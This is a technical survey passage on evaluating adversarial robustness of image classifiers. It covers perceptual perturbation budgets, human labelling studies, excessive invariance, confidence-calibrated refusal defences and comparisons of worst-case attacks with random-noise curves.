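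By LPIPS, the attack is about as large as a two-pixel crop, and by SSIM it is smaller. This supports the paper's description of the perturbation as small, though some of the changes were visible on close inspection. It also exposes a weakness in both measures, since neither rates the crop as the smaller change even though the crop alters nothing a viewer would care about. LPIPS and SSIM don't measure whether an image still belongs to its original class, so a budget stated in either would need the same human testing as one stated in ℓ∞.

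Borji's data let us compare some simpler measures directly with human accuracy. Between ℓ2 sizes of 1 and 2.5, a measure of texture similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.30 while human accuracy stayed at 88%. At size 5 the texture score was zero, although people still recognised most of the images. Another texture measure stayed close to 1 throughout, even after the pictures had become coloured noise. A score for how well edges were preserved fell only from 0.38 to 0.31 between sizes 8 and 16, while human accuracy dropped from 37% to 8%.

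Such measures can also fail to predict whether people notice an alteration. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), groups of 11 online workers judged whether photographs of faces had been digitally altered. For one attack, the majority was right on 47% of images at an SSIM-based distance of 0.013, 64% at 0.020, 60% at 0.025 and 68% at 0.031. The dip at 0.025 may be due to chance, since each attack's results come from only 100 images, but the relationship between distance and accuracy is too weak to support a precise threshold.

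### What a justified budget would have to cite

Carlini and colleagues let evaluators count any adversarial example beyond a chosen distance as a failed attack, as long as they state the distance. Stating it makes the score reproducible but doesn't justify the choice of distance.

A justification for a perturbation budget could begin with the smallest distance between classes, measured on the same dataset, at the same resolution and under the same norm, and note any mislabelled images that were removed. Finding this distance takes only a nearest-neighbour search. The distance can show that a budget is too large to be a fair test of perfect robustness, but it can't show that a smaller budget is safe.

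The stronger evidence is human accuracy on images attacked at the proposed budget. The attacks should target a model about as robust as the ones under test, since perturbations made against an ordinary model would make almost any budget look harmless. The evaluator should report the number of participants, the viewing time, the permitted answers and the same people's accuracy on the clean images. The evaluator could then choose the largest budget that keeps the drop from clean accuracy within a stated tolerance. By Bartoldson and colleagues' figures, an attack at 8/255 lowers human accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six percentage points, assuming it caused no errors on the images that nobody checked. An evaluator with a ten-point tolerance could therefore use 8/255, but one with a two-point tolerance would need a smaller budget.

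Another option is to keep the budget and discard the images that people can no longer recognize. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed their 727 invalid images, the model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score rose to 96.46%. But they had looked for invalid images only among those the model misclassified. Some of the images it classified correctly may also have been invalid, and these stayed in the test, so the filter biases the score in the model's favor. An attack on a different model would also make different images invalid, so the list can't serve as a fixed correction for a leaderboard.

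If the attacker's aim is to go unnoticed, the evaluator should cite how often people detect the change rather than how often they recognize the image, because people often see that an image has changed and still know what it shows. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, six people classified photographs overlaid with geometric patterns and stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) measured detection instead. Participants who compared clean and perturbed versions of an image detected a perturbation of size 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

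## What failure and success mean at large perturbations

Evaluators score robust accuracy against the original image's label. When a large perturbation changes the image's true class, this scoring marks a model wrong for predicting the new class and right for predicting the original one.

### Scoring an image whose class may have changed

Suppose an attacker perturbs an image that a model classifies correctly. Whether the model then succeeds or fails depends on what people see in the perturbed image and on the model's output.

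| What people now see | Model's answer | Did the model err? | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original class | The original class | No | Correct |
| The original class | Another class | Yes | Error |
| A new class | The original class | Yes | Correct |
| A new class | The new class | No | Error |
| A new class | A third class | Yes | Error |
| Nothing recognisable | The original class | No class is right | Correct |
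| Nothing recognisable | Another class | No class is right | Error |

The usual score is correct whenever people still see the original class. If people see a new class, the score is correct only if the model predicts a third class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports a lecture in which an attack changed an image of a house so that both the audience and the model classified it as a road. This case belongs in the fourth row, but a leaderboard would count it as an error.

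Human labelling by Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common such cases are on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Of the 2,629 attacked images counted as errors, the model arguably got about 280 right, because it gave the same new label as most of the human labellers. Another 440 or so showed nothing clear, which leaves 1,902 real errors. The number of errors among the images counted as successes is unknown.

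### Excessive invariance

A model shows excessive invariance when it keeps its prediction although the perturbation has changed the true class. This is the third row of the table. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the idea as the counterpart of the usual kind of failure. Write f(x) for the model's answer and o(x) for the answer a person would give. The two kinds of adversarial example x* are then:

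- excessive sensitivity: o(x*) = o(x) but f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- excessive invariance: o(x*) ≠ o(x) but f(x*) = f(x).

Jacobsen and colleagues found extreme examples of excessive invariance with an invertible network, which researchers can run backwards from its output to an image. The output contains as many numbers as the image, but the classifier uses only a few of them, the class scores, and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 ImageNet probabilities as the first.

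The network got 29.5% of ordinary ImageNet images wrong, about the same as some well-known networks of the time. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on a standard network. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for putting enough information about the class into its scores but doesn't penalise it for ignoring the rest of that information.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler case. A program that rounds every MNIST pixel to black or white before classifying the digit is very robust under ℓ∞, for the reason given in the previous section. Suppose an attacker turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes with a brightness of 0.45. A person sees a 4, but the program rounds the new strokes to black and still classifies the image as a 1.

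The same workshop paper shows that each kind of attack can miss errors that the other finds. The data are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates when it measures the point's distance from the centre. An invariance attack can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer stays the same. The usual kind of attack can keep a point on the outer sphere but shift some of its length into the ignored coordinates, so that the classifier calls it "inner". If every perturbed point must lie on one of the two spheres, the usual attacks find no errors starting from the inner sphere, and invariance attacks find none starting from the outer one.

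### Why robustness past a class boundary forces errors

As the previous section showed, if a model's prediction stays the same under every change up to the distance between two images of different classes, the model must be wrong on one of them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, apply this argument to the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of an image x, and call its size ε*(x). A model that is robust around x at any budget above ε*(x) must misclassify either x or the perturbed image.

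Choosing a budget below ε*(x) avoids this error but allows others. In one of their examples, a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. No single budget handles both pictures correctly, because a model that withstands every change of size 19 has to call the pineapple a goldfinch, and a model trained to withstand only smaller changes may fail on the goldfinch with noise.

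The conflict arises because ℓ2 distance doesn't match what people see. A better distance would put every picture of a goldfinch closer to the original than any picture of something else. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had it could classify every new image correctly by storing one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example.

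A model can be this wrong and still do well on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain how with an artificial dataset, which works roughly as follows. One feature is +½ or −½, and its sign defines the true class. Another is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the data that researchers collect, but not in the wider world. A model that uses only the second feature does well on the test set, and no ℓ∞ change below 1 alters its output. But an attacker can change the true class by moving the first feature slightly more than ½, without changing the model's output. At a budget of 0.99, the model's usual robustness score is close to 100%, yet the attacker can make it wrong on almost every input it had classified correctly.

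They suggest that MNIST contains features of this kind. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in that dataset and survives ℓ∞ noise of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

### Changing what MNIST digits show

To test this on real models, Tramèr and colleagues built images whose class changes within the usual MNIST budgets. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing. It then altered the original to resemble that digit as closely as the budget permitted. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if enough of them agreed on a new class.

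| Attack | Images whose class changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% is probably slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues state that at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the new class in those cases, but their three counts for this attack add up to 107 when there were only 100 images. The workshop paper on the same study gives 48 images instead of 55, and its counts add up to 100.

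The next table compares three models on the automatic ℓ∞ images. "Usual score" is accuracy against the original labels under standard attacks. "Agreement" is how often the model gave the new, human label to images whose class had changed. The adversarially trained model had a training budget of 0.3. Binary-ABS is a robust model that reduces each pixel to black or white.

| Model | Usual score at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.3 | Usual score at 0.4 | Agreement at 0.4 |
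|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The ordinary model does very badly on the usual score, but it agrees with people most often. The gap in agreement at 0.3 is weak evidence by itself, though. The agreement rates come from few images, with only 21 at 0.3, so 33% is seven images. The result also depends on which ordinary model is tested. A different one in the 2019 workshop paper agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images, the same as the robust models.

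Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence with a series of models trained at increasing budgets. Models trained at larger budgets recognised the new class less often. This effect also appeared at perturbation sizes beyond those the models were robust to. A model trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under a standard attack at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than an ordinary model to invariance attacks of that size.

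They also tested a model proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the 100 automatic images and only 12% of the 50 edited by hand. These percentages equal the shares of images whose class had not changed, so the model did about as well as one that always gives the original image's answer. The proof is correct, but it guarantees accuracy only against the original labels.

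The human results also limit the score a perfect classifier could reach, because it changes its answer whenever the true class changes, and the usual score counts this as an error. If an attacker can change the class of 88% of digits at 0.4, a perfect classifier scores at most 12%, and a model with a proven score of 87% must be wrong, for some permitted perturbation, on at least 75% of the digits. At 0.3 the same calculation gives a ceiling of 74%, below the adversarially trained model's 92%. Both ceilings are rough because they rest on 50 digits edited by one person, but a more skilful editor could only lower them.

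Some evidence points the other way. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found that *robust* networks make it harder to construct two images that look different to people but produce nearly the same internal values. That finding is compatible with the result of Tramèr and colleagues, who reply that it concerns a network's internal layers, whereas theirs concerns the network's final answer within a fixed budget.

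The experiments also cover only MNIST, because no other image dataset had models with strong robustness at large budgets. Training on rotated and shifted digits to reduce the invariance increased agreement with people, but models trained at large budgets still did worse than an ordinary model.

### Training at large budgets

Developers who simply raise the training budget run into this conflict. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 image of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. Standard adversarial training still teaches the model to answer "frog". When they raised the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, while accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 15.8% to 26.7%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training,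 the larger budget lowered accuracy even at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%.

Some permitted perturbations preserve an image's true class, and others change it. Ideally, the model should keep its prediction when the true class stays the same and predict the new class when it changes. This standard doesn't require any particular prediction for images that nobody can label.

Having people label every training image would be too slow, so their method relies on how the two kinds arise. An ordinary network uses many weak features that people don't notice, and an attack can fool it by changing those. A robust network relies on features that matter to people too, so an attack has to change these, which often changes what the picture shows. Addepalli and colleagues derive this for a simple artificial dataset. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues supports it for photographs, because attacks on a robust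 network changed what people saw.

For a final budget of 16/255, the training works as follows:

1. Start at 4/255, keep that budget for the first quarter of training, and then raise it steadily to 16/255.
2. Up to 12/255, use adversarial training that treats every perturbation as class-preserving.
3. Above 12/255, alternate between two kinds of training step.
4. In one kind, attack the model without regard to appearance, at 16/255 or more. Train the model towards a blend of its prediction for the clean image and its prediction for this heavily perturbed one, so that its answer may shift.
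5. In the other kind, penalise the attack for increasing LPIPS, the perceptual distance described in the previous section. The result should still look like the original, so train the model to answer as it does on the clean image.

LPIPS computed with an ordinary network did not distinguish the two kinds of perturbation, so the method computes it with an averaged copy of the model being trained. The table compares the method with AWP, the best earlier method that used no extra data, on a large CIFAR-10 network.

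| Test | AWP | Addepalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.36% | 85.32% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 56.17% | 58.04% |
| Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 | 30.87% | 35.31% |
| AutoAttack, 16/255 | 23.11% | 26.57% |

The paper treats the gradient-free result as the main one at 16/255 because those attacks tend to preserve the image's true class. The method improves accuracy against them by more than four points, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

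It is less clear how much of this comes from separating the two kinds of perturbation. On a smaller network, removing both special steps lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80.2% to 77.2% but raised accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. This would happen if some of those attacks change the image's true class and the full method predicts the new class. It would also happen if the full method were slightly less robust, and only human labels could show which explanation is right.

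The method also uses the model's own prediction as a substitute for a person's, which is a weak point. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, robust models' answers predicted people's answers less well than other people's answers did. Addepalli and colleagues also assume that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes the class of a CIFAR-10 image, but later labelling by Bartoldson and colleagues contradicts this.

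In the 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues, a model by Addepalli and colleagues ranks tenth of 20 by the area under its ℓ∞ curve. At 8/255 it scores almost the same as an older adversarially trained model (51.1% against 51.0%), but the area under its curve is about 11% larger. The larger area is consistent with training at a larger perturbation budget, though the benchmark scores every image against its original label.

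Training with large budgets still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *SORA* (2026), a faster form of adversarial training, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 cuts that accuracy from 87.9% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, reduce a similar loss at ordinary budgets by attacking some training images less strongly. They found that images very close to the model's decision boundary, which the model misclassifies at a tenth of the budget, contribute almost nothing to robustness, and that attacking them at full strength only lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Like Addepalli and colleagues, they don't treat every perturbation alike, but they sort images by distance from the model's boundary rather than by what people see, so their method doesn't address perturbations that change the true class.

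### When the right answer is to refuse

When an image shows nothing recognisable, a model that must name a class can't be right, but the usual score still counts the original class as correct. In the experiment by Borji described earlier, people could identify hardly any of the images at an ℓ2 size of 16, but a network still gave the original class for almost half of them. Borji considers it an open question whether robustness at small budgets makes a model more or less likely to name the original class for unrecognisable images.

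A model that can refuse has a better option. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, teach a model to become unsure as an image moves away from the original, and then reject every input on which its confidence is low. If an attack during training has size s and the training budget is ε, the target probabilities are a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and an equal share for every class, with weight 1 − λ, where

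λ = (1 − s/ε)^10.

With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 100% on a clean image, about 41% when the attack uses a tenth of the budget, and barely above the 10% of random guessing at half the budget. The hope is that the model will also stay unsure beyond the training budget. The confidence threshold is set so that the model refuses at most 1% of the clean images it would have classified correctly.

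This also eases the conflict between sensitivity and invariance. Suppose the data consist of two images of different classes that are exactly ε apart, and the first makes up 30% of the data. Standard adversarial training requires a confident, constant prediction around each image. The model can't satisfy this for both, so at best it misclassifies the rarer image, for an error of 30%. The method of Stutz and colleagues lets the model be confident at both images and unsure elsewhere, so its error can be zero.

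An attack counts as successful only if the model gives a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. The table shows the resulting error rates, calculated over the images for which an attack found a version the model accepts. The adversarially trained model could also refuse to answer, under the same 1% rule. The smaller ℓ∞ size for each dataset is the perturbation budget used in training.

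| Dataset and size | Adversarial training | Stutz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0% | 11.9% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |

At perturbations beyond the training budget, the method works very well on MNIST, helps on SVHN, and makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Another test, in which the attacker perturbs random noise to make the model confident in any class, comes closer to the case of an unrecognisable image. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model accepted 75% of these inputs, and Stutz and colleagues' model accepted none.

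In the benchmark by Scionis and colleagues, the same defence ranks last among the 20 CIFAR-10 models under all four norms, with a robust accuracy of 0.0% at the customary ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. This is due to the scoring rule, which counts an attack as successful as soon as a wrong class has the highest score, however low, and does not allow for refusals. Suppose a small perturbation leaves the correct class at 10.1% and a wrong one at 10.4%. The complete defence would refuse to answer, but the benchmark records an error. Such perturbations are easy to find because the training deliberately makes the scores nearly equal.

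The 0.0% is a fair result for the network used as a plain classifier, but it doesn't measure the defence that Stutz and colleagues designed. Even by their own rule, the CIFAR-10 model is mediocre, with an error of 68.4% at about 8/255, so a fairer benchmark would give it a score above zero but not close to the best.

Adding a confidence threshold to the benchmark's existing results would not be enough either. Its attacks count any wrong answer as a success, and the threshold would reject many of those answers. A proper test needs an attack that maximises confidence in a wrong class, and such attacks are harder to run. On SVHN, the best single attack gave this defence an error of 23.6%, while combining all the attacks gave 39.1%. For the adversarially trained model, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The gap for this defence is large enough that stronger attacks might well raise its error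 further.

Refusals can also do harm that the rule of Stutz and colleagues doesn't measure. If an attacker changes a photograph of a cat imperceptibly and the model refuses to classify it, the refusal isn't an error under their rule, even though a person could easily classify the image. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working has succeeded. Evaluators should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and count refusals against the model when people can still recognise the image.

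### Whether results at large budgets still mean anything

Results beyond the customary budgets can be meaningful if evaluators have more than the usual score at a single large budget. If robust accuracy is 10% at 32/255, some of the answers counted as failures may be correct, and nobody can tell how many from that score alone.

But if people still recognise an image as its original class, a model's failure on it is an error whatever the size of the perturbation. The norm serves only as an easy way to guarantee that the class hasn't changed, which is unnecessary once people have checked the image. The 1,902 CIFAR-10 failures that remained after Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images are therefore errors. The same check would work at 16/255 or 32/255, though it would leave fewer usable images and require more labelling.

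The smallest perturbation size that changes a model's answer is informative even without labelling images at large budgets. If the answer first changes at 1/255, where the true class is almost certainly intact, the model has made a mistake, whatever the image would look like at 32/255. A minimum-norm attack gives this size for every image. Evaluators only need people to check the images for which this size is large enough that the true class may have changed.

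A high score at a large budget can also indicate a problem. If people can no longer recognise the original class in most images at some budget, a model that still scores 90% is either excessively invariant or masking its gradients, which makes the attack fail. The evaluator can tell these apart by testing the model on images that people have labelled with a new class, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

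Evaluators can also choose images that are likely to keep their class when perturbed. Addepalli and colleagues observed that attacks change what low-contrast images show at fairly small budgets, while high-contrast images often still show the same object at much larger budgets. They therefore also reported large-budget results separately by contrast. Their method's advantage over AWP was greatest on the high-contrast images, where a failure is most likely to be a real error.

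## Worst-case failures compared with random noise of the same size

The robustness curve counts an image as lost if a single permitted perturbation makes the model wrong. A noise curve shows how common such perturbations are by plotting the average probability that the model is still right after a random perturbation of each size. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces this approach to work by Webb and colleagues in 2018 and calls the probability "probabilistic robustness". At the same perturbation size, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier can have a robust accuracy of 0% and still get more than 90% of randomly perturbed images right.

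### Why the gap grows with dimension

Suppose a linear classifier's boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance m from an image. The shortest perturbation that reaches it has length m and points straight at the boundary. A random perturbation of length L points somewhere else, and only its component towards the boundary matters. The squares of its components in all d dimensions add up to L². No direction is special, so each square averages L²/d, and a typical component is L/√d. With thousands of dimensions the component is almost normally distributed, which gives

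probability of failure ≈ Φ(−m√d/L),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When L = m√d, this is Φ(−1), or about 16%.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. The next table takes m = 0.5.

| Length of the random perturbation | Multiple of m | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | below 10^-190 |
| 5 | 10 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 10 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 28 | 55 | 16% |

For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the last multiple would be 388 instead of 55.

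Random noise would need a length of 28 to move an image across this boundary 16% of the time. Noise of that length changes a typical CIFAR-10 value by half the range from black to white. People in Borji's study recognised only 5% of images with random noise of length 16, so the noise would ruin the picture long before it reached length 28.

Even a little control over the direction of a perturbation closes most of the gap between random noise and the worst case. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, restrict the attacker to a randomly chosen subspace of k dimensions. The smallest successful perturbation is then about m√(d/k) long, where d is the number of input dimensions and m is the length of the smallest successful perturbation in any direction. When k is 1% of d, this length is about 10m, however large d is. They prove the result for linear classifiers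 and for decision boundaries that curve only slightly. On four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the average measured length was within 10% of the formula for every k they tested, down to 1% of d.

The derivation explains the gap between random and chosen perturbations, but not why the boundary is so close. According to some theorems, this closeness follows from high dimension itself if each class is spread smoothly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real image classes occupy such small regions that one of these theorems predicts nothing about them.

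They also attacked the same pictures at several resolutions, and the change needed per pixel generally fell as resolution rose. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change was ten times smaller at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64. The total ℓ2 length of the change still doubled, because the larger image has 39 times as many values. They leave open whether the data or the networks cause the effect.

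### Random failures in real networks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a small network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack caused about 90% of the test images to be misclassified. The team then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images and counted the images that were misclassified at least once. Random perturbations up to twice the length of the successful attack caused 0.2% of the images to be misclassified, compared with 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times. On an ImageNet network, the figure at ten times the length was only 2.5%.

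These rates are low, but they would be even lower if the boundary were flat. With 2,000 draws per image, the formula above predicts 41% on CIFAR-10 only when the noise is about 16 times the shortest failing length. Curved boundaries could explain the difference. A weak attack could also explain it, because it would overestimate m and make random noise look more effective by comparison.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the two kinds of failure in the other direction. They found the level of Gaussian noise at which a network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, and used it to predict the nearest failure. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value, a linear classifier has

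m = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate).

When σ is 0.1 and a model misclassifies 1% of noisy images, the predicted distance m to the nearest error is 0.23, while a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 away from the original. Ford and colleagues found that most images came close to the prediction on their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. The paper concludes that adversarial examples are no closer than we should expect from models that make some errors in noise.

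### Noise curves for differently trained models

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of robustness for 229 models. They report accuracy under noise only for images that the model classified correctly without noise. The table shows their figures multiplied by clean accuracy, to give shares of all CIFAR-10 test images. The three models in the table have the same architecture, and the noise is uniform within the stated ℓ∞ size.

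| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.08 | Noise, 0.10 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

Training on random noise improves the noise curve but does not help against AutoAttack. Adversarial training helps with both, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have little practical need for methods aimed at noise alone. Whether they do depends on how much noise they expect. On Zhang and colleagues' measure, the adversarially trained model leads at every noise size (at 0.03, it scores 99.6% against 97.6% for the ordinary model). Over all test images, however, it is nine points behind the ordinary model at 0.03, and it overtakes the noise-trained model only between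 0.08 and 0.10.

A noise curve also depends on the kind of noise. At a nominal size of 0.12, the ordinary model kept 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise but only 31% under Gaussian noise. Evaluators often don't know which distribution a deployed system will meet, a problem that *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses.

Sampling limits what the curve can show about rare failures. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite sample can verify that the share of failing perturbations is below some tolerance. A sample can still support that claim with stated confidence. If 2,000 random perturbations of an image all leave the answer correct, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of such perturbations fail, but can't rule out a failure with a probability of one in 70 million.

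### Adversarial sparsity

Sampling can't measure very rare failures, so Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, run an attack inside a restricted part of the permitted space. Adversarial sparsity is the average size that this part must reach before it contains a failure, so a higher value means that failures are harder to find. They define it for two norms, using only perturbations that spend the whole budget:

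- Under ℓ2, pick a random direction and find the smallest angle around it that contains a failing perturbation.
- Under ℓ∞, shift every value up or down by ε at random, then let the attacker reset a growing number of randomly chosen values until the model fails.

A binary search finds the angle or the number of values, and the result for each image is an average over 100 random starts. The measurement leaves out images on which the model withstands the attack.

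The CIFAR-10 models in the next table all have 0% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets, but they differ in sparsity.

| Model | ℓ2 sparsity (radians) | ℓ∞ sparsity (values out of 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0.147 | 77.7 |
| Training on patchworks of four images (RICAP) | 0.272 | 105 |

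JPEG compression and smoothing seem to remove some failures under ℓ∞ but none under ℓ2. RICAP, which is ordinary training on altered data, helps under both norms. Three adversarially trained models with 57.5% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ had sparsities of 209, 227 and 230.

Comparisons between models with different robust accuracies are harder to interpret. A model with 47% robust accuracy had the highest ℓ∞ sparsity, at 277, while one with 66% had 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that the more robust model no longer fails on the images that had few failing perturbations, so the most vulnerable images remain in its average.

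Sparsity doesn't measure the share of perturbations that fool the model, either. If every ℓ∞ perturbation that raised one particular value fooled a CIFAR-10 model, half of all perturbations would fool it, yet its ℓ∞ sparsity would be about 768, almost three times that highest figure. This is because half of the random starts would lower that value, and the attacker would then have to reset an average of about 1,536 randomly chosen values to reach it. On a flat boundary, ℓ2 sparsity is close to arcsin(m/ε), so it adds information to the minimum distance only where the boundary curves. Like other attack-based measures, sparsity is also too high when the attack misses failures, which is a particular concern for defences such as JPEG compression that can mask gradients.

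Sparsity still distinguishes models after robust accuracy has reached zero. At large ℓ2 budgets, an adversarially trained network had more than five times the sparsity of an ordinary one, even though almost no images survived the attack on either. The adversarially trained network's sparsity also had a small peak at its training budget of 0.5. Olivier and Raj suggest that adversarial training removed some failures at exactly that size while leaving smaller ones in place.

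### How typical is the failure an attack finds?

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, starts from a perturbation that an attack has found and measures how many of its neighbours also fail. Let v be its direction, scaled to length 1. The test draws

ξ = κv + z,

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the D input values, and rescales ξ to the size of the original perturbation. At κ = 0 this is plain random noise. As κ grows, the draws crowd around v until they match the attack's own perturbation. The share of draws that fool the model is the perturbation risk at that κ. Rossolini takes the fourth root of D as a reference value for κ, which is about 7 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

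He also built an attack for low values of κ. At each of its ten steps, the attack averages the gradient over ten noisy neighbours of the current perturbation, which steers the search towards directions where nearby perturbations also make the model fail. The table shows results for one network per dataset at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255.

| Attack | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, risk at κ ≈ 20 | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, risk at κ ≈ 7 |
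|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9% | 14.4% | 73.7% | 10% |
| Low-κ attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 93% | 13% |

PGD succeeds on every image, but the failures it finds are very isolated. The one-step method succeeds less often, but its failures have far more failing neighbours. The risk therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. The low-κ attack found wider regions of failure in the same ImageNet network, so PGD's 3.1% doesn't mean that the network has only narrow ones.

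Rossolini treats the reference κ as statistically plausible noise, which is too generous. On ImageNet, a draw at κ = 20 reaches about 20 standard deviations further along v than plain noise typically does. Plain noise would go that far less than once in 10^80 draws, so the 17.8% risk at this setting does not estimate how often random noise causes an error. His direct test, which tried 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted the image as broken if any one of them caused an error, is more informative. Noise still broke far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large budgets.

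At κ = 5, the images at highest risk were mostly ones the model had been unsure about before any change. Confident predictions became vulnerable in large numbers only at κ of about 50 or more. A model's confidence may therefore help identify images at risk from noise, although it is unreliable against a deliberate attack.

### When rare failures matter

If inputs vary only by chance, the expected number of errors is the probability of failure times the number of inputs. With random perturbations ten times as long as m, the linear classifier above would fail about once every 70 days on average if it processed a million images a day, which many users would accept. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues on similar grounds for requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all, since requiring it for all of them lowers accuracy.

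Someone who searches for the same failure can find it easily. The gradient of a linear classifier points straight at the boundary, so an attacker can reach it in one step despite the one-in-70-million figure. Sutton and colleagues call this combination dangerous because a classifier can look excellent in random tests and still be open to attack. Even without gradients, an attacker can make a rare failure likely through enough random attempts, as happens with language models.

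The argument from chance also requires the test noise to resemble the variation the system will encounter. Real variation includes fog, blur and compression, which change many pixels together. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved CIFAR-10 accuracy under noise but lowered it from 86% to 55% under the most severe loss of contrast. An ImageNet model trained on noise classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression. No one had searched for this failure, and an accuracy curve for independent pixel noise would not have predicted it.

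### What a noise curve adds

Plotting the two curves together separates the risk from chance from the risk posed by an attacker. For the ordinary model in the PRBench table, random noise of size 0.03 lowers accuracy by about two points, while an attack of the same size reduces it to zero. A developer who expects only such noise has little reason to give up 11 points of clean accuracy for adversarial training, but one who expects attackers has reason to do so.

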